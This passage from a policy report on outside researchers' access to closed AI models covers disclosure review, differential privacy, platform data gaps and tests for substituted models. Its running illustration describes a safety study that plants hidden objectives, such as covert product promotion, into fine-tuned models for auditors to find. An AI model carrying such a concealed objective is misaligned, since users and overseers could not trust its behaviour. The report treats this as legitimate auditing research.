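For most studies of behaviour, a programme could start with the fine-tuning interface and focus on protecting the training files and logs. The developer will want the files checked for dangerous content, which the intermediary can do. The contract should name the few security staff who may open the files in an emergency and require the developer to report each time they do. Studies of a model's internal workings will need a cluster account or a third-party site. The case for a third-party site is stronger when the findings are more threatening to the developer.

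*Illustration.* The team chooses the fine-tuning interface because examples alone are enough to plant an objective and the student can log in from abroad. But anyone who reads the 20 training files can see what the team planted, and some of the auditors work for the developer. So the intermediary screens the files for dangerous content, and the developer blocks its audit staff from the files and the training logs. The auditors receive the tuned models under random labels. If security staff have to open a file, the developer tells the panel, which decides whether the team should replace that run. The nonprofit researcher also wants to study how the planted objective changes the model's internal activity, but that would require a cluster account, so the team leaves it for a later study.

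## Checking what leaves the secure environment

A secure environment protects confidential material only if someone also checks what researchers take out of it. Researchers have to take results out to publish them, and even a table of averages can reveal one firm's revenue. Statistical agencies have detailed rules for checking tables and regressions, but they didn't write those rules with trained models in mind.

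### What counts as a disclosure

*Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identity disclosure, in which a reader works out whose record she is looking at, from attribute disclosure, in which she learns a new fact about a particular person or firm. FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) counts even a close estimate of someone's income as a disclosure, and it usually counts revealing that a firm appears in the data as one too.

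Agencies can reduce the risk by withholding detail, for example by merging or blanking cells in a table, or they can deliberately add error to the figures. The Census Bureau mostly withholds detail from the results of FSRDC projects, while Facebook added error to its link data. Both methods make the results less useful. Hundepool and colleagues advise agencies to set the highest risk they will tolerate and release the most useful data they can within that limit.

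### From the census server to the researcher's inbox

Suppose an economist at an FSRDC has run regressions on factory wages and wants to take the results out. She puts them in a folder with the programs that produced them, a memo describing each sample and a count of the people or firms behind every figure. The project's principal investigator has to agree to the request. The center's administrator then checks the documents, looks for risks and may ask for changes.

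If the administrator is satisfied, the request goes to a disclosure avoidance officer at Census headquarters, who can approve most requests alone. Under FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), difficult requests, such as those with very many figures, small samples or an unusual format, go to the Disclosure Review Board, which also sets the rules. The researcher has to explain to the board why she needs the output as it stands, in terms someone outside her field can follow. Approval typically takes six weeks, after which the Bureau emails her the files.

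Until then she can't take handwritten notes home or email a result from memory, even to a Bureau employee.

The rules depend on what she wants to release. The main ones below come from FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023).

| Output | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Number of people or firms in a sample | Rounded; any number below 15 appears only as "N < 15" |
| Median | Usually replaced by the average of at least 11 values around the middle |
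| Highest or lowest value | Withheld unless at least 11 people or firms share it |
| Scatter plot of individual records | Generally refused; a smoothed density plot may pass |
| Regression coefficient | Rounded to four significant digits |
| Program code | Must not contain or hint at confidential data |

The rule on code covers details that researchers might overlook. A line that selects incomes above 100,000 is usually acceptable, but one that selects incomes above 104,326 isn't, because such a specific number probably came from the data. A comment such as "Only a few observations were dropped here" is also a problem because it describes the sample.

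### How a total gives away one firm

Every figure must be based on at least three people or firms. Figures from tax data need more for small areas, up to 100 firms for a ZIP code. But a minimum count doesn't protect a firm that dominates its industry.

Suppose three firms have revenues of $70 million, $25 million and $5 million, and the Bureau publishes their total of $100 million. The second firm can subtract its own revenue from the total and conclude that the largest firm earned at most $75 million, which is only about 7% above the true figure.

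The p% rule blocks totals like this one. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the Bureau may release the total only if

X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) × x₁.

The left-hand side is the remaining firms' contribution, which is also the error in the second firm's estimate. If p were 10, the remaining firms would have to contribute at least 7. They contribute 5, so the Bureau would withhold the total.

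The 10 is only an example, because the Bureau keeps the real value of p secret. Anyone who knew p could infer from publication that the second firm's estimate was at least p% too high, and could use that to tighten their own.

A rule that looks only at the largest firm's share would miss some of these cases. Giessing (2004), in *Methodological Background of Cell Suppression in τ-ARGUS*, gives an example where two firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The largest firm has half the total, so a rule that blocks totals where one firm's share is above 90% would allow the total to be published. The second firm could then subtract its own figure from the total and estimate its rival's to within 2%.

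Blanking the risky cell may not be enough. If a table gives revenue for the whole food industry and for every branch except milling, anyone can find milling's revenue by subtraction, so the agency has to blank a second cell. Giessing shows that this can also fail. If the agency blanks the cells for milling and brewing, and each branch has only one firm, readers can still work out the two firms' combined revenue, and each firm can subtract its own to get the other's.

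### Why regression coefficients pass more easily

The economist's coefficients are much safer than a table of totals because each one mixes information from all the observations. In an ordinary linear regression, the estimated coefficients are (X′X)⁻¹X′y, where X holds the predictors and y the outcomes. Ritchie argues in *Operationalising ‘safe statistics’* that nobody can normally recover an individual value from this expression. Comparing two regressions that differ by one person doesn't isolate that person's data either.

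Two averages can together reveal a single firm's revenue. If 20 firms have average revenue of 50 million dollars, their total is 1,000 million. If the researcher adds one firm and the average rises to 54 million, the new total is 1,134 million, so the added firm earned 134 million.

Safe Researcher Training (2025) accordingly calls regression coefficients "low review" statistics, which a reviewer can usually publish, and tables "high review" statistics, where a reviewer has to check the specific numbers. The FSRDCs still check regressions, though less strictly. For most analyses of business data, researchers must show that no firm dominates any of the money or employment variables they used. For a linear regression, they can usually show instead that there are enough firms and that no firm supplies too many of the observations.

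Ritchie's classification has exceptions. If a regression has a separate category for breweries and the sample contains only one brewery, the model fits that brewery's outcome exactly. Someone who knew it was the only one, and knew all its other characteristics, could calculate the outcome from the coefficients. Ritchie considers that too unlikely to justify checking every regression, and some guidelines remove the remaining risk by having researchers withhold at least one coefficient.

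A dishonest researcher could also design a regression so that a coefficient reveals a chosen value. Ritchie replies that there is no evidence that anyone has done this in any country, and that accreditation should deal with deliberate misuse. This answer is reasonable for economists, who seldom have any use for one firm's secret, but less reassuring for AI research, where some projects train models to conceal things and a reviewer couldn't tell from the output whether the model conceals anything else.

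### Why early results stay inside

The Bureau strongly discourages researchers from taking out intermediate output, meaning results they don't expect to publish, though they may produce as much of it as they like inside the facility. At the research data center of the CDC, the US public health agency, the *Output Policies and Procedures* don't allow intermediate output to leave at all.

One reason is that early samples change. If the economist releases the average wage at all factories and later the average for all but two, a reader may be able to work out the average for those two. The Bureau calls the leftover group an implicit sample, and it has to pass the same tests as the others. If a researcher drops a few faulty records after her first request, the early release may therefore prevent her from publishing the corrected result.

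Early results also count toward a limit on estimates. With enough figures from the same sample, an intruder might reconstruct individual records by finding the data that fit all the figures. An officer can therefore approve at most 5,000 estimates from the same or closely related samples, and no more than one for every 30 people or firms in the sample. For a sample of 60,000 people, the officer can approve 2,000 estimates before the board has to decide. Corrected versions count again, and the Bureau adds up estimates across requests, so splitting a large request doesn't avoid the limit.

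Researchers who want early feedback can choose to release only an effect's direction and whether it is statistically significant. These releases normally don't count toward the limits and get a faster review. AI projects could similarly let a team report that an audit found more planted objectives than chance would predict, while holding the transcripts for a full check.

### Differential privacy

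The limits on volume are rules of thumb and don't measure how much an intruder could learn from the 5,000th estimate. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what each release can reveal, but it requires adding noise.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in only one person's data, and let M be the procedure that adds noise and releases a result. M is differentially private with privacy loss ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

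Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105. Adding one person's data can therefore make any result at most 10.5% more likely, so an intruder can learn very little from the result about whether that person is in the data. This holds whatever else the intruder knows.

Privacy losses add up. Ten releases with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1, which is a much weaker guarantee (e¹ is about 2.7). A provider can set a total budget and divide it among its releases, but a smaller share means more noise. A standard way to protect a count adds noise with an average size of 10 at ε = 0.1 and 100 at ε = 0.01. Noise averaging 100 makes little difference to a count of a million but hides a count of 12.

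Facebook's link data use action-level differential privacy, which protects individual actions instead of people. Here, D and D′ differ by a single action, such as one user clicking on one link. The published figures reveal little about whether that click took place. But privacy losses add up across actions, so someone who clicked on 500 links gets weaker overall protection than someone who clicked on a few.

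Facebook added normally distributed noise, which satisfies a variant of differential privacy called zero-concentrated differential privacy. This variant measures privacy loss on a different scale, ρ. If one action changes one count by 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, ρ is 1/(2σ²). With σ = 10, ρ is 0.005 for one click and 0.5 for 100 clicks on different links. Facebook added more noise to views than to shares, which makes sense because people see far more links than they share.

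### What the noise does to research

Noise makes results less precise, and it can also make them wrong on average. Suppose a researcher wants to know how one variable, the predictor, affects another. The predictor has a true variance of 100, and the provider adds independent noise with a variance of 25. The noise spreads out the observed values of the predictor without changing the outcome, so the fitted line becomes flatter. In a large sample, the estimated slope shrinks to

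100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

of its true value. An effect of 2 looks like 1.6, and collecting more data doesn't fix it. With several noisy predictors, some effects can look too large or even have the wrong sign.

*Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Georgina Evans and Gary King, 2023) adapts existing methods for measurement error to correct this bias in the Facebook data. The correction works because the provider publishes the amount of noise. In the example, the researcher observes a variance of 125 and subtracts the known noise variance of 25 to recover 100. She then divides her estimate of 1.6 by 0.8, the ratio of 100 to 125, and recovers 2.

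The correction can't restore the lost precision. Dividing by 0.8 also makes the standard error 25% larger. If the predictor's true variance were only 5, the slope would shrink to a sixth of its true value, and correcting it would multiply the standard error by six.

A provider that adds noise to its data must publish how much it added. If it altered the data secretly, even with good intentions, researchers would get biased results and have no way to correct them.

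### Whether Facebook needed the noise

King and Persily had argued that aggregation, vetting and audits made the noise unnecessary. The dataset also left out links with 100 or fewer public shares. Ritchie observes that nobody has caught a researcher building regressions to extract secrets, which partly supports King and Persily's argument.

Supporters of differential privacy reply that aggregation alone doesn't protect people if someone can combine enough figures, and that vetting and audits depend on how researchers behave, a real worry after Cambridge Analytica. Differential privacy protects users even if a researcher breaks every promise. The Census Bureau gives a similar reason for moving toward methods with mathematical guarantees.

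That is a good argument for adding noise to data that anyone can download, but a weaker one for tables that a few approved researchers can use only inside Facebook's environment, where the company can watch what they do and restrict what they take out. Facebook might reasonably have shown those researchers the exact figures and added noise only to the results they published. But the company feared a fine, and a mathematical guarantee was probably easier to defend to a regulator than a judgement about who could be trusted.

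### Reviewing for confidentiality without approving findings

A reviewer who can block the release of a table could also use that power to block a conclusion. The Bureau's rules try to prevent this. In the methods handbook, "approve" refers only to disclosure risk. Each paper must carry a disclaimer that the views belong to its authors, and the Bureau doesn't review it to the standard of an official publication. If the economist finds that an official wage series is badly wrong, a disclosure officer has no grounds to withhold the result as long as it doesn't reveal confidential information about the people or firms in the data.

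The U.S. Census Bureau has more influence through its control of a project's scope. It won't release results on a question outside the approved proposal, even if they are safe to release. A researcher who finds something unexpected must ask to expand the project, which FSRDC calls rare and limits to two expansions per project. The Bureau can also turn down proposals on sensitive topics, so it can prevent some findings without editing a paper.

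The Bureau also wants to avoid even the perception of disclosure. AI developers should not adopt that aim, just as they should not adopt the public-trust criterion for proposals.

The other two regimes, Social Science One and the DSA, also leave researchers in control of their findings, except that Social Science One's commission members needed Facebook's permission to publish anything based on internal material. The DSA's vetting conditions don't require researchers to get the platform's consent to publish, though they must still protect personal data.

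| Regime | What review may stop | Who decides on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| FSRDC | Confidential information and results outside the approved project | The researchers |
| Social Science One | Data leaving the environment against the access rules | The researchers, but not commission members |
| DSA non-public data access | Uses that break the conditions of access | The researchers, who must publish |

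For training access, the contract should list the grounds for withholding a result, such as personal data, specified trade secrets and methods that would help someone cause serious harm, but embarrassment should not be one of them. The reviewer should have to identify the problem passage and suggest the smallest change that would fix it. If the team disagrees, the intermediary should decide.

The scope rule also needs loosening. Safety researchers often don't know what a model will do until they've trained it, so a team that finds an unexpected danger should be able to report it even if it wasn't in their proposal.

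### What could leave a training project

A training project produces outputs that a census project doesn't. It records a loss curve, which plots the model's error as training proceeds, and it may save checkpoints partway through a run. The older regimes offer some guidance on what to check, but none measures the main risks.

| Item | What a reviewer could check | What the older rules don't measure |
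|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which run produced them; whether the file contains the whole model or only an adapter | What the model can do and how easily someone could retrain it |
| Checkpoints | The same, plus which others have already left | What someone could learn by comparing them |
| Model outputs | Personal data, dangerous instructions, total volume | How much another model could learn from them |
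| Loss curves | Labels, rounding, number of points | What they reveal about the developer's methods or training data |
| Training data | Personal data, ownership, dangerous content | Whether the examples would produce the same behaviour in another model |
| Code | Passwords, internal names, secret settings | How much the method would help someone remove safeguards |
| The paper | Whether its figures match cleared results; listed secrets | How much the description would help someone repeat a dangerous experiment |

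Fine-tuned weights are generally riskier to release than regression coefficients, though both are numbers fitted to data. Coefficients are fairly safe because there are many more observations than coefficients. Fine-tuning often adjusts millions of parameters on a few hundred examples, and the model can memorise some of those examples and repeat them later. The full weights of a tuned model also contain nearly everything in the original, so releasing them would amount to releasing the closed model. An adapter file contains only the changes, but its dimensions can still reveal something about the size of the developer's model.

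Checkpoints are the closest equivalent to intermediate output. Someone with two checkpoints can subtract one from the other to see what the training between them changed. A study may need this comparison, so the team should be able to make it inside the environment and take out a summary.

A census rule that limits the volume of output can fit training research badly. The FSRDCs count every data point in a graph as an estimate. If a team recorded the loss at 2,000 steps in each of 20 runs, the loss curves would contain 40,000 estimates, eight times the officer's limit, though they would probably reveal very little. A reviewer could ask for fewer points. But one short answer from a model might contain a complete recipe for a weapon and still be within a limit on volume.

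The volume of model outputs still matters, because someone with enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it. A programme could limit the total number of answers a team takes out and add up its requests, as the Bureau does, but it would have to set the limit without a good measure of how much each answer reveals.

Differential privacy can help protect personal data in the training files. A team can limit each example's influence during training and add noise, which makes it hard to tell whether any particular example was used. But this doesn't show whether the tuned model is dangerous, because dangerous behaviour can come from hundreds of examples together. Reviewers also have no agreed budget for hazard, like the privacy budget ε, that they could divide among releases.

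The Bureau prefers researchers to write code and papers outside the environment where they could have done so without the confidential data, and to keep that material out of the review. A team could likewise publish a standard training method without asking the developer, and submit for review only the settings or results that depended on special access. The programme would still need experts to review new methods that could be dangerous no matter who used them.

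Until better measures exist, weights and checkpoints should stay on the developer's machines by default. Detection rates and simplified loss curves can go through a quick check. Reviewers should spend most of their time on transcripts, training examples and new methods, where they need to read the material and understand what someone could do with it.

*Illustration.* After the audits, the team asks to release its detection rates, loss curves, code, training examples and some transcripts. The tuned models stay with the developer. The reviewer removes an internal server name from the code and clears the loss curves after the team reduces the number of points. The reviewer holds the training examples until the developer has deleted the 20 models, so that nobody can use the examples to identify a model still in use. Two of the five auditors work for the developer, and if the paper gives their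 combined detection rate, each can use her own to work out her colleague's. Both agree to let the team publish the combined rate. The developer then asks the team to remove the statement that its audits missed most of the planted objectives. The reviewer refuses because the statement contains no personal data, trade secret or dangerous method.

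## Verifying that the access supplied is complete and genuine

Providers can use output review to check what researchers take away, but researchers have fewer ways to check what they were given. A dataset that leaves out half of a country's users can look normal, and so can a model tuned without some of its training examples. The provider may not know about the fault either, so tests have to detect honest mistakes as well as deception.

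### The users missing from Facebook's data

In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the American figures in the Social Science One data on shared web addresses covered only about half of its US users. Researchers had been using the data for about two years. Facebook had included only people who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. It told researchers that the data for other countries did not appear to be inaccurate, according to *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021).

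Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, discovered the error when he found that the research data didn't match Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report, a public account of the most popular content on the platform, published in August. Engadget quotes Megan Squire, one of the researchers affected, as saying that 47 people joined a call about the error and that all their projects were at risk.

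Other researchers couldn't verify the public report either, because they had no access to the data behind it. So Giglietto's comparison could show that two Facebook sources disagreed, but the explanation had to come from Facebook.

Researchers would have struggled to find the gap using the dataset alone, because it held noisy totals for groups of users rather than individual records they could count. If Facebook had published the number of US users the tables covered, anyone could have compared it with the user numbers the company gives investors. Such a total takes little work to produce, and every access programme should require one.

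### How the share threshold distorted results

Facebook had openly left out web addresses with 100 or fewer public shares to protect privacy. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, tested how this affected estimates of how much fake news Americans click on. For comparison, they used a representative panel of people whose desktop browsing Nielsen records. They drew 1,000 addresses that panel members had opened from Facebook's news feed in December 2018 and looked for each one in Facebook's dataset.

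The dataset included 84% of the fake news addresses, but only 50% of those from other news sites and 23% of the rest. People often click on a shop's advertisement without sharing it publicly, so the public-sharing threshold removed much more of that material than of fake news.

| Share of clicks, December 2018 | Fake news | Other news | Not news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, all addresses | 2.5% | 24% | 74% |
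| Panel, only addresses also in Facebook's dataset | 7% | 39% | 55% |
| Facebook's dataset, original version | 10% | 38% | 52% |
| Facebook's dataset, corrected version | 7% | 36% | 57% |

The original dataset made fake news look four times as common as it was in the panel. After Facebook supplied the missing users' data, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran the analysis and reported in an addendum to the paper that the overstatement had fallen to about three times. The missing users had clicked on fake news much less often than the others. The main finding about the threshold still held.

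The correction also offered an explanation for a gap in the first paper. Fake news made up 10% of clicks in Facebook's dataset but 7% in the panel, after the team limited the panel to addresses in that dataset. The gap could have had innocent causes, such as the panel not covering phones, but in hindsight the missing users probably caused it. The paper had reported the gap about six weeks before Facebook announced the error. A programme should give researchers a contact at the provider who is required to investigate such discrepancies.

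The threshold can also create trends over time. Suppose 1,000 links get 95 public shares each in one month, and a change to Facebook's ranking raises that to 105 in the next. Actual sharing rises by about 11%, but in the dataset it rises from zero to 105,000 shares.

Giglietto's *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* examines this problem in 46 countries from 2017 to 2021. Countries with very different politics and media had nearly identical monthly curves. An apparent surge in sharing at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic was largely the end of a rise that began in mid-2019. The paper attributes the similarity to changes in how Facebook ranked posts, which altered how likely a link was to cross the threshold. That explanation relies partly on leaked company documents and is hard to confirm from outside, but the matching curves are reason enough to distrust comparisons over time.

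### Audits of research interfaces

*Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, March 2026) reports that research interfaces omit about 50% of the content on Instagram's Explore feed and 25% of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. The article doesn't name the study behind these figures, but they match those in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026).

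Bekavac and Mayer ran two automated accounts that posed as users interested in politics. One browsed Instagram from July to November 2024, before the US election, and the other browsed TikTok in January and February 2025, around the German election. The researchers recorded everything the platforms sent to the accounts, over 4,000 posts in all, then looked for the same posts through the official research tools.

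The 50% figure for Instagram is out of date. For much of the study period Meta gave full data access only for accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the posts came from smaller accounts. Meta has since lowered the cutoff twice.

| Minimum followers | In force from | Posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% |

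Most of TikTok's 25% gap probably consists of videos that ordinary users could no longer see either. Bekavac and Mayer queried the research interface between March and June 2025, and by early March 23% of the collected videos had been deleted or were otherwise unavailable on TikTok itself. The missing videos still bias research, because only 54% of the political videos remained online, compared with 79% of the others.

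Researchers also get less information about each post. Instagram sent the browser 236 fields for one post, but Meta's research interface returned 100. Some of the missing fields appear to record fact-checks or reduced distribution, though Bekavac and Mayer had to infer this from the field names. They used only one account per platform, so their percentages may not hold for other users or topics.

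In an earlier audit of TikTok, *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) requested data on about 260,000 videos from volunteers' viewing histories. Of these requests, 70,239 failed without explanation. The team checked TikTok's website and found that most of the missing videos were still public.

Part of the problem was a fault in batch requests. Researchers could request 100 videos at once, but if one was no longer public, the interface sometimes withheld others that were still public. The team recovered about 12,000 videos by requesting them in new batches and individually, but still couldn't analyse about one in eight of the original 260,000. These included advertisements, videos from Canada (which TikTok's documentation says are excluded), and a statement by TikTok's chief executive that had over 30 million views.

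Entrena-Serrano and colleagues then set up a public dashboard that requests ten of the missing videos every day. It helps other researchers tell whether a failure is their own mistake, and it would show if TikTok fixed the problem.

Both audits began with items the researchers already knew existed. Someone who searches an interface by keyword can't tell what is missing from the results. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, want official audits to do the same by comparing what a platform delivers with what its users see. An auditor who only confirms that an application portal exists would miss every fault described here. Such comparisons usually depend on scraping, which platforms often try to prohibit.

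### A feed that changed during an experiment

Complete data can also mislead if the system changed during the study. One of the Meta 2020 election experiments gave some participants a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that those participants saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people who kept the ranked feed. A reader could conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

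In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Those changes reduced misinformation in the control group, which still had the ranked feed. Guess and colleagues replied that they had already cautioned in their paper that results could differ in other circumstances.

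The two positions are compatible. The experiment could correctly measure the difference between the feeds people had in late 2020 and still be weak evidence about the feed they had in an ordinary year. Readers needed to know what had changed and when, so a provider should keep a dated log of changes to the system under study and give it to researchers before they publish.

### Data catalogues

The catalogues that the EU's delegated act requires could help with these problems, because researchers can't judge whether data are complete without a description of what the provider holds. In a September 2026 talk, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues so far underdeveloped and highly superficial, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). GESIS was about to launch a monitor to track them.

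Meta's entry for the data on shared web addresses, which GESIS reproduces, gives the dates, the rule of 100 public shares and how to apply. It doesn't mention the bias the rule creates or the users who were missing from the data until 2021. A better entry would list known errors, past corrections and the number of people covered.

Nobody outside the platforms has yet been able to use the DSA procedure to compare an entry with the internal data it describes. When Weller spoke, coordinators had not approved any application for non-public data.

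### Four questions for training access

A team that trains a closed model has to answer four questions about the service it gets. For each question, the developer can supply a record and the team can run its own check.

| Question | Record from the developer | Check by the team |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the stated model version? | A code that identifies the exact weights, and notice of any change | Fingerprint the model's answers and repeat the test |
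| Did training use every example? | Numbers of examples received, rejected and used | Plant harmless markers in the file |
| Did the developer apply the requested settings? | Settings and number of training steps for each run | Change one setting and look for the expected effect |
| Do hidden filters alter the answers? | A dated list of filters and added instructions | Plant an obvious harmless behaviour and see if it comes through |

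Both the records and the checks matter, because the checks are imperfect and a developer's record can be wrong, as Facebook's description of its data was.

### Detecting a substituted model

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes model substitution, in which a provider secretly answers with a different model from the one it advertises, and warns that this can invalidate research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints from unofficial resellers and found that 11 failed an identity check and another 3 deviated substantially from the official model. Some answers to GPT-5 requests resembled those of other companies' models.

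This is weak evidence about developers, who have less reason to fake their own products. But models behind official interfaces also change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked the probabilities that models assigned to possible next words and detected a change in Grok 4 at xAI, its developer, and another in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure platform. A change could be a harmless software update, but researchers in the middle of an experiment would still want to know about it.

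The more precise tests need a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API's answers with those of an authentic copy the tester runs on their own machine. The test uses ordinary-looking queries so that a dishonest provider can't recognise it and switch to the real model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with a provider that substitutes only some answers. The tester runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising it finds each word, or part of a word, in an answer. If s is the actual surprise at each position, H the surprise the model would expect there and σ² its variance, the score for the whole answer is

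z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).

Honest providers often adjust how random a model's answers are, which shifts all the scores together. The method corrects for that shift, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the provider if the count is higher than honest providers' configurations would normally produce.

With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider substituted 10% of its answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. But it never detected the substitution in one setting, even with 400 requests, where the substitute was an older release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings. That may be the most realistic case for training access, because a developer could route requests to an older version by mistake.

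With a closed model, only the developer or a secure third-party site could run these tests. Other methods need no copy of the model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asks models trivial questions, such as to pick a random number between 1 and 100, and records how often each answer appears. Models have strong preferences, which differ from one model to another. Across 165 models, the full test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that it accepted 7.3% of wrong models and rejected 7.3% of right ones when the cutoff was set to make the two rates equal. With roughly a hundred queries, the rate stayed below 11%.

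*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect later changes to a model using prompts where two answers are tied as the most likely. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones.

A team can fingerprint the base model before training and compare the result with the fingerprint of the version ordinary customers use. Without this check, a developer could supply a special research copy, and the results might not apply to the product. Tuning will change the fingerprint, so the team needs a new one for each tuned model as soon as training ends.

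### Markers that show whether examples are missing

Suppose a team adds invented facts to its training file, each in a single example. One is that a made-up town called Orvenby painted its lighthouse green in 1911. After training, the team asks the model what colour Orvenby's lighthouse is. If the model doesn't answer green, the example may never have reached the training run.

If the provider silently drops 5% of examples at random, each marker has a 95% chance of surviving. The chance that all 59 markers survive is

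0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048,

so the team has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. With 58 markers the chance is just under 95%. To catch a loss of 1% with the same confidence, the team would need 299.

This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The provider can't recognise the markers and take special care of them.
- The loss affects markers as often as other examples. The team can help by scattering them through the file, so that a cut at the end doesn't spare them all.
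- The model answers correctly if it trained on the marker and can't guess the answer otherwise.
- The markers don't change the behaviour the team is studying.

The second assumption fails if a safety filter removes examples classified as dangerous. All the harmless markers would survive, and the team would wrongly conclude that its file was complete. Safety research is likely to lose examples this way, so the developer should report every rejected example and the reason.

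The third assumption is also demanding, because a model may not learn a fact from one example. If it learns only 80% of the markers, the team would expect about 12 of the 59 to fail even when nothing is missing. If 5% were missing, only two or three more would fail. Telling these cases apart with 95% confidence in both directions would take roughly 1,200 markers. Training on the file more than once may help the model remember, but the team would need a trial run to confirm this.

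Existing techniques are coarser. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) presents a method for detecting whether a model was trained on a marked collection, but the method needs on the order of tens of marked documents to be reliable. It also assumes that the provider isn't trying to defeat the test.

### Asking the developer for proof

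A cooperative developer could prove that it followed the instructions. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for this based on hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the underlying numbers.

The developer first publishes a hash of the base model. During training, it divides the work into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps, and sends the researcher hashes of the numbers at the edges of each block. After training, the researcher picks some blocks at random, and protected hardware on the developer's side recomputes them and reports whether the results match. The researcher never sees the weights, and the developer can't prepare only the blocks that will be checked because it doesn't know which ones the researcher will pick.

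The arithmetic is similar to that for the markers. If the developer mishandled 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random would reveal the problem about 65% of the time, and checking 29 would reveal it about 95% of the time. The researcher can also concentrate on the blocks where training examples enter the model, which would expose a selective filter that harmless markers would not detect.

On a model with 14 billion parameters, the system made training 11% to 28% slower and stored 179 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 examples. That overhead looks manageable for a small research job, but frontier models are probably much larger. The developer would also have to build the system into its training software, and the researcher would have to trust the protected hardware.

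Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, would remove the need for that hardware. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses them to prove that a tuned model came from a stated base model, dataset and settings, though the base model is public. The main obstacle is the time needed to produce the proofs. Jin and colleagues cite a system that can take 15 extra minutes to prove a single word or word fragment of output from a model with 13 billion parameters.

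### Settings and hidden filters

Without such a proof, a team can vary a setting to test whether the developer applied it. For example, it could train one model with a single pass over the file and another with four. If the second model hasn't memorized more of the markers, the developer may have ignored the instruction. This test catches large errors but would probably miss a slightly different learning rate.

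Filters are harder to find because providers alter outputs for ordinary reasons. According to *API-TAIL*, one model developer's own endpoint appeared to apply a penalty for reusing words. In a study of covert product promotion, that penalty could make a model tuned to promote a brand mention it less often, so the auditors might miss an objective that the training had planted.

To check for this, the team can train one model to end every answer with the name of an imaginary company. If the name doesn't appear, either the training failed or something changed the answer afterwards. The team then needs the developer's records to find out which. This test would miss a filter that looks only for dangerous content, so someone from the intermediary should also inspect the filters directly.

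Having every team run all these tests would be wasteful, so the intermediary could fingerprint the available models daily and publish the results, as Entrena-Serrano and colleagues did for TikTok. If a test fails, the developer should tell every affected team, keep the logs and repeat the faulty runs for free. As with researchers' breaches, the contract should be lenient about honest errors that the developer reports promptly.

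As an illustration, suppose the team scatters 59 facts about invented towns through each training file. In a trial run, the base model answers none of the questions about these facts correctly, and the tuned model answers them all correctly. All 20 models get the same facts, so the facts don't help the auditors identify the planted objectives. After the twelfth run, the model gets four of the questions wrong. The developer discovers that its upload tool cut off the end of the file and repeats the run. During the audits, the fingerprint of another model changes. The panel's engineer finds that the weights are the same but that the developer has added a default instruction about recommending products. The developer removes it for the study, and the auditors examine that model again.

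## Provider resistance and what has overcome it

Fingerprints and markers help only researchers whom a provider has let in. Many never get in, because a company can accept access in principle and still turn researchers away or wear them down. The fullest record of this is the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X after officials read its internal documents and interviewed researchers.

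| Method | Documented case |
|---|---|
| Privacy-law objection | Facebook cited a US consent decree when it shut out New York University's Ad Observatory |
| Contract terms | X's terms banned scraping, the automated collection of what a website shows its visitors |
| Repeated questions | X questioned one applicant for four months, then rejected him for being based outside the EU |
| Prices and quotas | X charged $5,000 a month for a tenth of the posts that Twitter had given academics free |
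| Narrow definition of "data" | X argued that the DSA's wording pointed to aggregated figures |
| Legal action | X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticised it |

The methods can reinforce one another. A researcher who can't afford the official interface may consider scraping, but her university's ethics board is unlikely to approve a study that breaks the platform's terms. A US federal judge dismissed X's lawsuit in March 2024, but a suit can frighten other researchers even if the company loses. X's application form also asked about board members, shareholders and "indirect" funding. Two researchers told the Commission they suspected X of mapping who pays for research in their field. X said the questions helped applicants show their independence.

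### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

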